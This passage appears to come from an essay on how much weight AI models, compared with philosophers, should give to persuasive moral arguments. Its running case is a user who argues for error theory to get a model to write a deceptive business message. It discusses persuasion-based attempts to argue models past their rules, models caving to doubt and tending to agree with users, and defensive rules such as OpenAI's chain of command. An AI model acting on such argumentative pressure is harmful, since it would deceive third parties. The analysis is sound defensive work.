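A philosopher who remembers earlier attempts can discount the twentieth heavily and give a newcomer's first attempt full credit, whereas the model has to apply this average estimate to both. The developer might be able to help by looking for repeated attempts across conversations, which the model can't do.

The allowance also matters more for some checks than for others. If the model misses a bad inference from step 4 to step 5 once in a million times, twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one miss to about one in 50,000, which is still negligible. Repeated attempts matter much more for step 3, where the model's check is weak.

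The model should allow for persistent users' repeated attempts only once. If its estimate of the mix of senders counts every conversation separately, it already includes those attempts. Lowering the scrutiny ratio for them as well would discount honest users' arguments twice.

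## Where each one's starting commitments come from

Discounting an argument protects a reasoner's existing beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Heavy discounting therefore makes sense only if the reasoner's starting commitments, the beliefs and values it holds before hearing the argument, are reliable enough to deserve protection. Models and philosophers acquire these commitments in different ways.

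### Training and upbringing

Developers first train a model to predict human writing, in which people condemn lying, excuse it and argue about it. They then train it on sample replies, and usually on comparisons that mark one reply as better than another. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models' values changed during these later stages. Training on sample replies largely set the models' values. Training on comparisons from widely used datasets then changed those values little, because the better and worse replies expressed similar values. When the researchers made comparisons with a wider gap in values, training on them could override what the models had learned from the sample replies.

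Much of a model's moral knowledge probably comes from its early training on human text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models have many of their abilities before developers turn them into assistants, and that the later training mostly affects style. Even so, a model can learn the arguments for and against lying from human text and then learn from its developers which side to take.

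Developers may also instil beliefs they never state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), such training moved six models' answers 14 to 23 points towards the underlying belief, even on kinds of items left out of the training.

A philosopher's starting commitments come from evolution, upbringing, experience and study. Some of these sources seem better than anything a model has. For example, a philosopher has been lied to and knows what happened as a result, while a model has only been trained on written accounts of lying. A philosopher also chooses what to study, though those choices can shape beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth.

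*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on the world. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

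A model was probably trained on the work of both groups, so its starting commitments don't depend on which group's work it was exposed to. But if the sample replies used in its training all take one side, they could shape those commitments much as a philosopher's university does.

### "You only believe that because of your training"

The user in the error theory conversation could stop defending the six steps and instead attack the model's confidence that deceiving the business partner would be wrong. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is meant to undermine a belief by explaining where the belief came from, without offering evidence that the belief is false. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

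1. The model believes that the deception would be wrong because its training gave it that belief.
2. The training would have given it that belief whether or not it was true.
3. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, having the belief is no evidence for it.
4. The model has no other good evidence that the deception would be wrong.
5. So the model should not be confident that the deception would be wrong.

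Premise 1 is roughly right, but a cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Human writing contains reasons against lying, such as the harm people suffer when they act on false information. If the model's belief rests on those reasons, training is how the model learned them. That also casts doubt on premise 4.

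Premise 2 is much more plausible for some beliefs than for others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train models to deny being conscious, whether or not they are. If so, a model's denial is no evidence either way. By contrast, if a model said 2 + 2 = 5, developers would correct it because the answer is false.

Beliefs about lying fall somewhere between these two. People condemn lies partly because they have seen what lies do, and they would probably write about lying differently if it were harmless, so to that extent the training text is sensitive to the facts. Error theorists agree that lies do harm, but they deny that the harm gives everybody a reason not to lie, whatever they want. People might have written the same books even if no such reasons existed. Premise 2 is therefore weak against the belief that the lie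 would hurt the business partner, but much stronger against the belief that step 3 of the user's original argument is false.

The words "whether or not it was true" also raise a difficulty. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, which makes it hard to say what training would have produced if they had been. A more workable question is how often this kind of training instils false moral beliefs, though nobody can measure that without already knowing which moral beliefs are false.

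Premise 3 fits the odds formula. If the model would have the belief whether or not it was true, having it multiplies the odds that it is true by 1. The model's confidence should then depend on its other evidence, which may still strongly support the belief, so this doesn't show that the belief is false.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes arguments of the same form about whether models have minds. For example, some people argue that models talk about conscious experience because they learned from text that describes it, so their talk is no reason to think they are conscious. Here too, the explanation removes a piece of evidence that models are conscious without proving that they aren't.

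### When an origin should worry the believer

Every belief has causes, so a debunking argument that worked against any belief with a cause would leave nobody with justified beliefs. At the other extreme, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even strong evidence of error, such as learning that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine.

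Vavova's own example is an experiment on priming. Volunteers read data about whether pet therapy helps elderly patients and become convinced that it does. The experimenters then reveal that a video shown beforehand contained hidden cues that made half the volunteers misread the data, but won't say which half. A volunteer can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy works, so they must have read the data correctly.

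The experimenters might also have been primed at some point, but they have no particular reason to think so, while each volunteer has evidence that error is quite likely. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken about it. That reason has to be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it.

The odds formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a volunteer first gave pet therapy a 50% chance of working, that unprimed readers reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and that primed readers always conclude that it works. A volunteer who concludes that it works should be 90% sure if they know they were unprimed, but only about 63% sure if there is a 50% chance they were primed.

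A user who tells a model "Your training might have misled you" is raising a possibility that any reasoner faces. To show that the model is probably wrong, the user needs evidence of a particular fault. Such evidence exists for some of a model's habits, including its tendency to agree with users, but it is harder to find for the belief that self-serving lies are usually wrong.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people often explain away a model's claims to have feelings as products of training, yet treat its denials as evidence, although training shapes both. The user who wants to deceive the business partner makes a similar mistake, because training also produced the model's verdict that it can't find a fault in step 3.

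### Turning the argument on people

A philosopher faces the same argument with "evolution and upbringing" in place of "training". As Vavova notes, evolution may have inclined people towards certain beliefs because those beliefs helped them survive and reproduce, rather than because they were true. Models learn from what people write, so they have probably inherited many of the resulting errors. The user has inherited them too, and relies on the same sense of what is plausible when judging step 3.

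A company decides what a model's later training rewards, and its commercial interests may lead it to reward some answers whether or not they are true, especially answers about its products or about what models are. Parents can have such interests too, but children from other families grow up with different views and can challenge what those parents taught, whereas every copy of a model has the same mistakes from its developer.

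Researchers can test how a model's beliefs depend on its training far better than they can in a person. They can train another copy on different examples and compare the two, but nobody can go back and send Cohen to Harvard in 1961. Showing that different examples would have produced a different belief isn't enough to debunk the belief. A child who learned geography from an accurate atlas would have believed different things if the atlas had been inaccurate, but that is no reason to distrust what the child learned.

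The debunking argument is therefore stronger against a model than against a philosopher on questions where the model's developers have a stake in the answer. On an ordinary question, such as whether it is wrong to lie for profit, the difference is smaller.

### How well models reason about ethics

A record of good moral judgement would be more reassuring than a respectable origin. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers some evidence of such a record. It reanalyses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' essays had scored only about 60% to 75% against those lists. Zhu and Lazar instead had models write the lists, as the philosophers had done.

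On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists. The researchers also compared 11 models with the philosophers on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. They counted 2.26 times as many points made only by the model as points made only by the philosopher.

The philosophers' lists partly caused the low essay scores. By the benchmark's rules, 44% of the points were too specific. After two models rewrote those points in more general terms, the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts.

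The evidence that models can identify considerations is stronger than the evidence that they can weigh them. About 45% of the points that only models made concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers made slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878). Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' content, so the test may reward long lists more than good judgement. More general points are also easier to cover.

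Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no philosophers wrote essays for comparison, and that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning behind it. They add that a model could do well on these tasks and still let irrelevant framing sway its answers.

### Bad smells and reworded questions

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of irrelevant influence by putting short texts or pictures before moral questions. The 30 texts and 30 pictures were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic, another a foul smell. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

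In dilemmas without a clear answer, the texts changed a model's probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 points.

Unpleasantness explained little of that fall. In these clear cases, unpleasant texts never lowered the probability by more than 9 points compared with neutral ones, so almost any extra text seems to have disrupted Llama's judgement. Emotional content mattered far more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones.

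Three of the four models were tiny, and in the dilemmas they had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning. People may have similar weaknesses. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics question whether such experiments are valid.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers. They used four scenarios, including one in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts that appealed to duty, three to consequences and three to character. They gave all 36 prompts to three small open models, translated the answers into formal logic, and compared those from the same scenario and moral approach.

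The highest reported contradiction rate was 78%, or 7 of 9 pairs of answers, all about the mother and all in response to appeals to duty. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even 18% may be too high. Some prompts asked about opposite actions, such as lying to the mother and telling her the truth, so they were not all rewordings of the same question. In one pair that the researchers discuss in detail, Llama answered both times that the lie might be justified and that the right choice depends on the circumstances. The supposed conflict comes from how the researchers formalised the two statements.

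A consistent model can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write better moral arguments, using its own comparisons of those arguments as the reward. The training made the model more consistent but did not improve it on the other measures.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
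| Changed its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

These studies suggest that some of a model's commitments deserve more protection than others, though they don't show how stable the largest models of late 2026 are. If a model condemns self-serving lies in every context and wording, that belief at least doesn't depend on the details of one prompt. Its verdict on a close dilemma deserves very little protection if the verdict changes after a description of a bad smell.

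### When self-doubt cuts both ways

The user could also object that if the model is too unreliable to trust its own check of the argument, it shouldn't trust its belief that the deception is wrong either. Models can be vulnerable to this kind of challenge. In the tests by Sokol and colleagues, they gave up even plain truths after conceding general doubts about what they could know.

Fantl points out that someone can be bad at one kind of judgement and good at another. Even if we doubt that a model can find a subtle flaw in one step of an argument, we don't automatically have reason to doubt that it can recognise a harmful lie.

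Some doubts are more general, however, and those should affect the starting belief too. Suppose the user's argument multiplies the odds that the deception is not morally wrong by 1.5. A model that starts out 97% sure it is wrong should still be about 96% sure after hearing the argument. If the model then learns something about its training that would have justified only 70% confidence at the start, it should end up about 61% sure. The self-doubt greatly lowers the model's confidence, but it gives the model no reason to prefer the user's conclusion.

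The objection does mean that a model can't cite its general unreliability as a reason to ignore an unwelcome argument and still be 97% sure of its own view, because that unreliability affects its view too.

### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

If the user's challenge succeeds, the model might judge that its belief about lying is unjustified but keep holding it, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Agolli (2026) asks in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* whether an AI agent in this condition should always give up the belief.

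In Agolli's main example, an agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't find a specific mistake. This time the warning is misleading. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified, but keeps believing it.

The software is first-order evidence, and the warning is higher-order evidence. Agolli describes three positions on what to do when they conflict:

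- **Defeat views** hold that the warning cancels the support that the software gave the conclusion, so the agent should give the conclusion up.
- **The right-reason view**, which Michael Titelbaum defends, holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Since the agent's reasoning was sound, it should keep the conclusion and give up the judgement that it is unjustified.
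- **Level-splitting views** hold that the software can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the judgement against it. The agent may rationally have both.

An agent has a practical reason to obey such warnings even if the philosophical dispute remains unresolved. If most warnings are right and the agent can't tell which ones are misleading, it makes fewer mistakes by obeying them all. Agolli replies that an AI agent might be able to tell them apart to some extent, using information that isn't available to its self-assessment.

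A made-up example in the paper shows how this could work. An agent has received warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 came from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning. It gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each defective one. It also has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the defective ones.

| What the agent keeps | Sound | Defective | Score |
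|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Conclusions with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Conclusions with the signal that its self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment in this example uses different information and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent would keep because of the signal, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. A judge that is accurate overall can therefore often be wrong when it would overrule the agent.

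Agolli proposes comparing what each capacity can detect. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent should examine that conclusion more closely. Designers should make the agent withdraw rejected conclusions only if they have evidence that this helps it separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The rejections are still useful in the example, because 44 of the 101 rejected conclusions are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones.

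Agolli grants that no study has shown that current models have such a signal. The paper cites research in which a program that read a model's internal states scored 0.85 at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model itself scored 0.74. The signal in the example would score 0.95.

A yes-or-no signal present for 85% of the sound conclusions and 15% of the defective ones would score 0.85. An agent that relied on it would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 defective ones, for a total of −50, so it would do better to give up all its conclusions.

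The proposal is also harder to apply to ethics than to software. Engineers can check how reliable the agent's signal is by testing whether a security flaw is real, but nobody can test a model's persistent sense that lying is wrong in that way. However, someone who tells a model that its training has misled it usually also lacks a track record comparable to the nine-in-ten accuracy of Agolli's evaluator.

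### The cost of never being persuaded

Arguments cannot correct a model that gives them no weight. This is a serious problem because the human writing models learn from contains many moral mistakes. For example, many educated people once defended slavery. A model that had learned its values from their writing, and gave no weight to arguments for abolition, would have kept defending slavery. Its developers could retrain it, but they might share the mistake or fail to notice it.

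Discounted arguments can still correct a false belief if they carry some weight. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a false moral claim. If each independent argument against the claim multiplies the odds that it is false by 1.5, eight arguments will bring the model's confidence below 50%. If each multiplies the odds by 9, two are enough. A philosopher can come across eight arguments over several years, but a model without stored memory would need to encounter all eight in one conversation.

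*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) is an early attempt to train models to be neither gullible nor stubborn. It had models debate trivia questions, then used the debates to train three kinds of model. One learned only to resist wrong answers, another only to accept right ones, and the third learned both.

Models trained only to resist persuasion became better at rejecting misinformation, but they also rejected good corrections. On an even mix of good and bad persuasion, training models to accept the good as well as resist the bad raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. It also made Llama 3.1 70B adopt misinformation 38 percentage points less often, and stopped it from changing its answer when someone asked whether it was sure.

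These models changed their answers mainly when they already assigned a high probability to the rival answer and a low one to their own. That works well for trivia, but a model with a firmly held mistaken value will assign a low probability to the correct view. This kind of training may therefore help least with such values, even though they most need correcting.

It also needs a list of right answers, which ethics doesn't have. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues avoided the need for one by having their model judge the arguments itself. The model became more decisive but still sided with the narrator almost as often. Researchers could instead start with moral claims that hardly anyone disputes. They could train one copy of a model to reject such a claim, leave another copy unchanged, and measure whether good arguments correct the first copy more often than bad arguments mislead the second.

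## Acting on a conclusion straight away

A philosopher who becomes convinced that nothing is morally wrong can publish a paper saying so and still keep every promise. A deployed model may have much less time between reaching a conclusion and acting on it. The user who presents the six steps about moral error theory also wants a message falsely telling a business partner that a buyer has pulled out. The model could write that message in its next reply and, if it has an email tool, send it.

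### Defending a view without living by it

Philosophers often defend views they aren't sure of, and some defend views they don't believe. Bart Streumer is an extreme case. In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) he argues that nobody, himself included, can believe the error theory about reasons that he defends.

Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) starts from the fact that able philosophers disagree. If this disagreement should stop them from being confident, then philosophers are irrational if they believe their controversial views, and seem insincere if they defend those views without believing them. Barnett suggests that philosophers can sincerely hold the view that their own reasoning supports once they set the disagreement aside, even if they don't believe it all things considered.

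One of Barnett's examples is a team of five that answers logic problems by majority vote. A member works out one answer, then hears a more reliable teammate vote for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the teammate is right 75% of the time, everyone else is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two answers started out equally likely, the member should now give their own answer about a 44% chance of being right. But the team is right about 85% of the time if everyone votes for the answer they worked out themselves, compared with 75% if they all copy the teammate. The member should therefore vote for their own answer even though they think it is probably wrong, but if they had to bet their savings, they should bet on the teammate's.

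Alexandra Plakias argued in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that authors may publish claims they don't believe without saying so, because their disbelief has no bearing on the merit of the work. Sarıhan (2023), in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*, replies that this depends on why they disbelieve the claims. If an author is unable to believe a conclusion for no reason they can name, readers lose nothing by not knowing. But authors often doubt a claim for reasons that bear on whether it is true, and readers could use those reasons. Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, thinks the critics are picturing cagey or dishonest authors, when many are just underconfident.

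This dispute is about publishing, which lets other people examine an argument. The author doesn't have to act on the conclusion while others examine the argument.

### Descartes's temporary house

In Part III of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes compares his plan to doubt all his opinions to pulling down a house to rebuild it. The owner needs somewhere to live during the work. Descartes likewise drew up what the English translation on IntraText calls a "provisory code of morals", so that he could act decisively while he suspended judgement.

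Descartes's first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country and otherwise to follow moderate opinions, partly because a moderate opinion, if wrong, would lead him less far astray than an extreme one. He also avoided binding promises, since he expected his judgement to improve. His second maxim was to act firmly even on doubtful opinions once he had chosen them, like travellers lost in a forest, who should keep walking in one direction instead of wandering about or staying put.

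The code let Descartes keep following a custom while he questioned whether it had any justification. But it doesn't settle how strong the case for a new opinion has to be before someone acts on it. Walking straight ahead makes sense in a forest, where almost any way out is better than none, but it is dangerous near a cliff.

### How sure is sure enough

The required level of confidence depends on what happens if the conclusion is true and what happens if it is false. Let p be the probability that it is true, after allowing for everything that might make the argument misleading. Let B be the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and H the harm of acting on it if it is false, both compared with not acting. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile only if

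p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose the harm would be 99 times the benefit. The threshold for acting is then 99%, so an argument that raises the probability from 1% to 8% doesn't change what the reasoner should do. To reach the threshold from 1%, the argument's selection ratio and scrutiny ratio would have to multiply to 9,801. The table shows the same calculation for other stakes, also starting at 1%.

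| Harm if false, compared with benefit if true | Threshold for acting | Product of the two ratios needed |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 4.8% | 5 |
| Equal | 50% | 99 |
| 9 times | 90% | 891 |
| 99 times | 99% | 9,801 |

In the first row, the argument that reaches 8% is strong enough to act on, because even a weak argument can be a good reason to change what one does when the change is easy. Someone might hear an argument that prawns suffer badly, think it probably wrong, and still have good reason to order something else.

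A model can require a higher probability before acting on a conclusion without believing the conclusion any less. If the threshold is 99%, a reasoner who gives the conclusion a 1% chance and one who gives it 80% will both do nothing, so a model's refusal to act doesn't show that it has discounted the argument.

A model makes mistakes when it mixes up how confident it is in a claim with how confident it needs to be to act on it. Suppose it has good grounds to be 95% sure of a claim, and the threshold for acting is 90%. The threshold already accounts for the stakes, so if the model lowers its confidence to 85% to be safe, it counts the stakes twice and refuses when it should act. It also misinforms a student who only wants to know how plausible the claim is if it reports the lower number.

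Some philosophers, including Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have argued that whether someone knows a claim can depend on what they stand to lose by acting on it. Even on that view, higher stakes change what counts as knowledge, not how probable the claim is.

### Many copies with the same weights

A common argument for extra caution is that every copy of a model has the same weights, so reasoning that persuades one copy to do something harmful might persuade thousands of others on the same day. When a philosopher is persuaded, only one person makes the mistake.

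But if the conclusion is true, thousands of copies also do good by acting on it. With n copies, the harm becomes nH and the benefit nB, and the threshold is

nH ÷ (nH + nB) = H ÷ (H + B)

Multiplying both sides by n doesn't change the threshold, because the n cancels. But a larger scale makes it more important to get the probability right, and may justify more checking.

Shared weights also make the outcome more extreme. Suppose a conclusion has a 95% chance of being right, and the harm if it is wrong is 9 times the benefit B if it is right, so that acting on it gains half of B on average. A million people who act on a million unrelated conclusions like this will almost certainly gain about 500,000 B in total. A million copies that act on the same conclusion have a 95% chance of gaining a million B and a 5% chance of losing nine million B. The average is the same, so the difference matters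 only if a very large loss is worse than the sum of many small ones.

Users may also share an argument that works, especially one that permits something harmful. Sharing makes the model more likely to encounter the argument when its conclusion is false, so this effect belongs in the selection ratio and shouldn't be counted again in the threshold.

### What raises the threshold

A very large loss is sometimes worse than the sum of its parts. One false message about a buyer misleads one business partner, but if AI assistants wrote such messages for everybody who asked, people would also stop believing the honest ones. Suppose the harm in a single case is 9 times the benefit, so the threshold for acting is 90% confidence. If a shared mistake makes the total harm 11 times the sum of the separate harms, the threshold rises to 99%. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of cases, which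 lowers the threshold. For instance, the thousandth copy of a leaked secret does little further damage.

Acting everywhere at once also removes the chance to learn from the first mistake. Suppose there are 100 occasions to act on a conclusion, and the first attempt reveals whether it is true. Each action brings a benefit B if the conclusion is true and a harm H, 99 times as large, if it is false. Someone who takes the occasions one at a time risks H once for a possible gain of 100B, so they should try if the probability that the conclusion is true is above H ÷ (H + 100B), or just under 50%. If 100 copies of a model act before anyone sees a result, they risk 100H for the same gain, and the threshold rises to 99%. A developer can recover some of the chance to learn by releasing a new model to a few users first.

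Learning this way requires a visible result. If the business partner believes the lie and the deal goes through, the outcome doesn't show whether the lie was wrong. A philosopher who tried such a lie would therefore learn no more about whether it was wrong than a model that wrote many of them.

A model also needs more confidence before acting when the possible harm can't be undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back. To use invented numbers, if the harm of a wrong deletion is 9 times the benefit of a tidy inbox, the model should be 90% sure before deleting. If the inconvenience of restoring an archived email is half that benefit, 33% is enough to archive it.

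When an action is irreversible but can wait, the model should compare acting now with acting after someone has checked. If the check would settle the question and the delay reduces the benefit by D, acting now is better only if p > H ÷ (H + D). If the harm is again 9 times the benefit, and waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth, p must be above 98.9% to justify acting immediately.

Humans can face these risks too. A minister who signs one regulation can repeat a mistake in thousands of places, and a philosopher can do something irreversible. But models are in this position more often, and a copy answering a user usually can't tell what the other copies are doing.

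### Six steps and one message

In the error theory conversation, the user asks for several things that require different levels of confidence in the argument. Explaining error theory does little harm even if the theory is false. The statement "I found no flaw in step 3" describes only the model's own checking, so it can be true even if the conclusion is false. The message to the partner requires more confidence because it deceives a real person outside the conversation.

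In an earlier illustration, the model was still about 96% sure that the deception would be wrong after hearing the user's argument, which leaves a probability of about 4% that the user's conclusion is right. If the harm would be only 4 times the benefit, that probability would have to reach 80% before the model should act on the conclusion. The model should therefore decline, and it doesn't need to find the flaw in the argument first.

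Even that threshold may be too low. If error theory is true, neither the partner's loss nor the user's profit gives any moral reason for or against the lie. Measured in moral reasons, B is then zero, so the threshold is 100%. Jacob Ross makes the related argument in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that, when deciding what to do, people can set aside theories on which no option is better than any other.

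The user could reply that they still have a self-interested reason to pursue profit. But the partner has the same kind of reason not to lose money, and error theory gives the model no ground for preferring the user's interest to the partner's. The model can instead offer to draft an honest message asking to renegotiate, which gets the user some of the benefit without the deception.

### Whether refusing is insincere or irrational

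A model that reports finding no flaw in an argument, gives the conclusion a 4% chance and declines to act on it is not being hypocritical, though the user may say so, because it has said what it thinks and acted accordingly. Inventing a flaw to justify the refusal would be insincere. Sarıhan's point about authors applies here too, so the model should also give its reasons for doubt, such as specialists' continuing disagreement about step 3.

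Another objection is that refusing to act is irrational, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion. But the model hasn't accepted the premises; it has only failed to refute them. The objection would be fair if the model thought the conclusion was 95% likely to be true, required only 80% to act, and still refused. It would then need another justification, which might be a fixed rule against this kind of action.

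Following a rule can be sensible even when one's own judgement favours an exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model meets 10,000 arguments for breaking a rule, and only 10 of them have true conclusions. If it accepts 90% of the arguments for true conclusions and 1% of those for false ones, it accepts 9 good exceptions and about 100 bad ones. Each accepted exception then has about an 8% chance of being good, but a model that didn't account for how rare good exceptions are might assign each one a probability of 95%. Following the rule strictly would make the model miss the 9 good exceptions but avoid about 100 bad ones.

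The rule therefore protects against overconfidence, and a well-calibrated model would need it less. But the strict rule does worse than the overconfident model if the good done by the average good exception is more than about 11 times the harm done by the average bad one.

### OpenAI's rules on being argued with

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec takes the strict approach for its most important rules. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then further instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from the business that built the product, then the user's. Lower-ranked text should not affect how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule, even if it contains a moral or logical argument. According to OpenAI, the model "should generally refuse to engage in arguments" about how such rules apply to its current actions.

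The same restriction covers the model's own earlier messages. If a user gets a model to agree to five steps of an argument and then claims it must therefore break a fixed rule, the model should give its earlier agreement no authority. This helps protect the model because a record of past agreement can make models more likely to agree again.

This restricts conduct but not discussion. The 2025 version also asks models to encourage intellectual freedom, so a model could debate error theory at length. The rules also don't depend on error theory being false. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often deal with questions with no single moral answer that everyone can agree on. All of the company's rules would still apply if step 3 were true.

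However, the rules may not forbid this particular lie. Under the 2025 version, models should not refuse requests unless the chain of command requires it, and they should not enforce morality. But its fixed rules are partly meant to keep models from helping people break the law, and lying about a buyer to get money from a partner could be fraud. A user who wanted help under these rules would do better to argue about the details of the deal than about metaethics.

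OpenAI also defends detailed rules by arguing that a model sees very little beyond the current interaction. Rules reduce how many judgement calls it has to make with so little information. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One of them is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people an action affects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the example, those people would include the business partner.

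Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, which suggests that the restriction on arguments survives in some form. Users can now override the guidance on limiting side effects, which used to be fixed. But unless explicitly told otherwise, a model must still treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when it seems to be in a test. A suspicion that the partner is fictional would therefore not justify writing the lie.

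The new version also asks models to flag their disagreements with decisions. A model that became convinced one of its rules was wrong could say so and keep following it. Its developer could spend months examining the argument, consult people outside the company, and change the rule for every copy if the argument held up. This resembles Descartes's arrangement, except that he wrote his own temporary code and meant to rebuild his beliefs himself. The model's arrangement depends on somebody at the company reading what it flags.

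### When refusing does the damage

When two of the fixed rules in the 2025 version conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. That makes sense if wrongly acting usually does more harm than wrongly holding back, but in some cases it doesn't. The harm of wrongly holding back includes whatever people lose when the model declines to act on a true conclusion.

Suppose a user writes that a child has swallowed some tablets, that the emergency line isn't answering, and that the model should therefore discuss dangerous doses despite its usual reluctance. The model can't check the story. If the benefit of answering a true request is, for illustration, 19 times the harm of answering a false one, then answering does more good than harm on average when the story has more than a 5% chance of being true. Waiting could also do irreversible harm, and if every copy of the model refuses such requests,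 the mistake affects every family that asks.

Refusing to write the lie does much less harm. The user can write a short message to the business partner without help, so refusing may not prevent the deception either. But this reduces both the harm and the benefit of helping, and if it reduces them in the same proportion, the threshold is still 80%.
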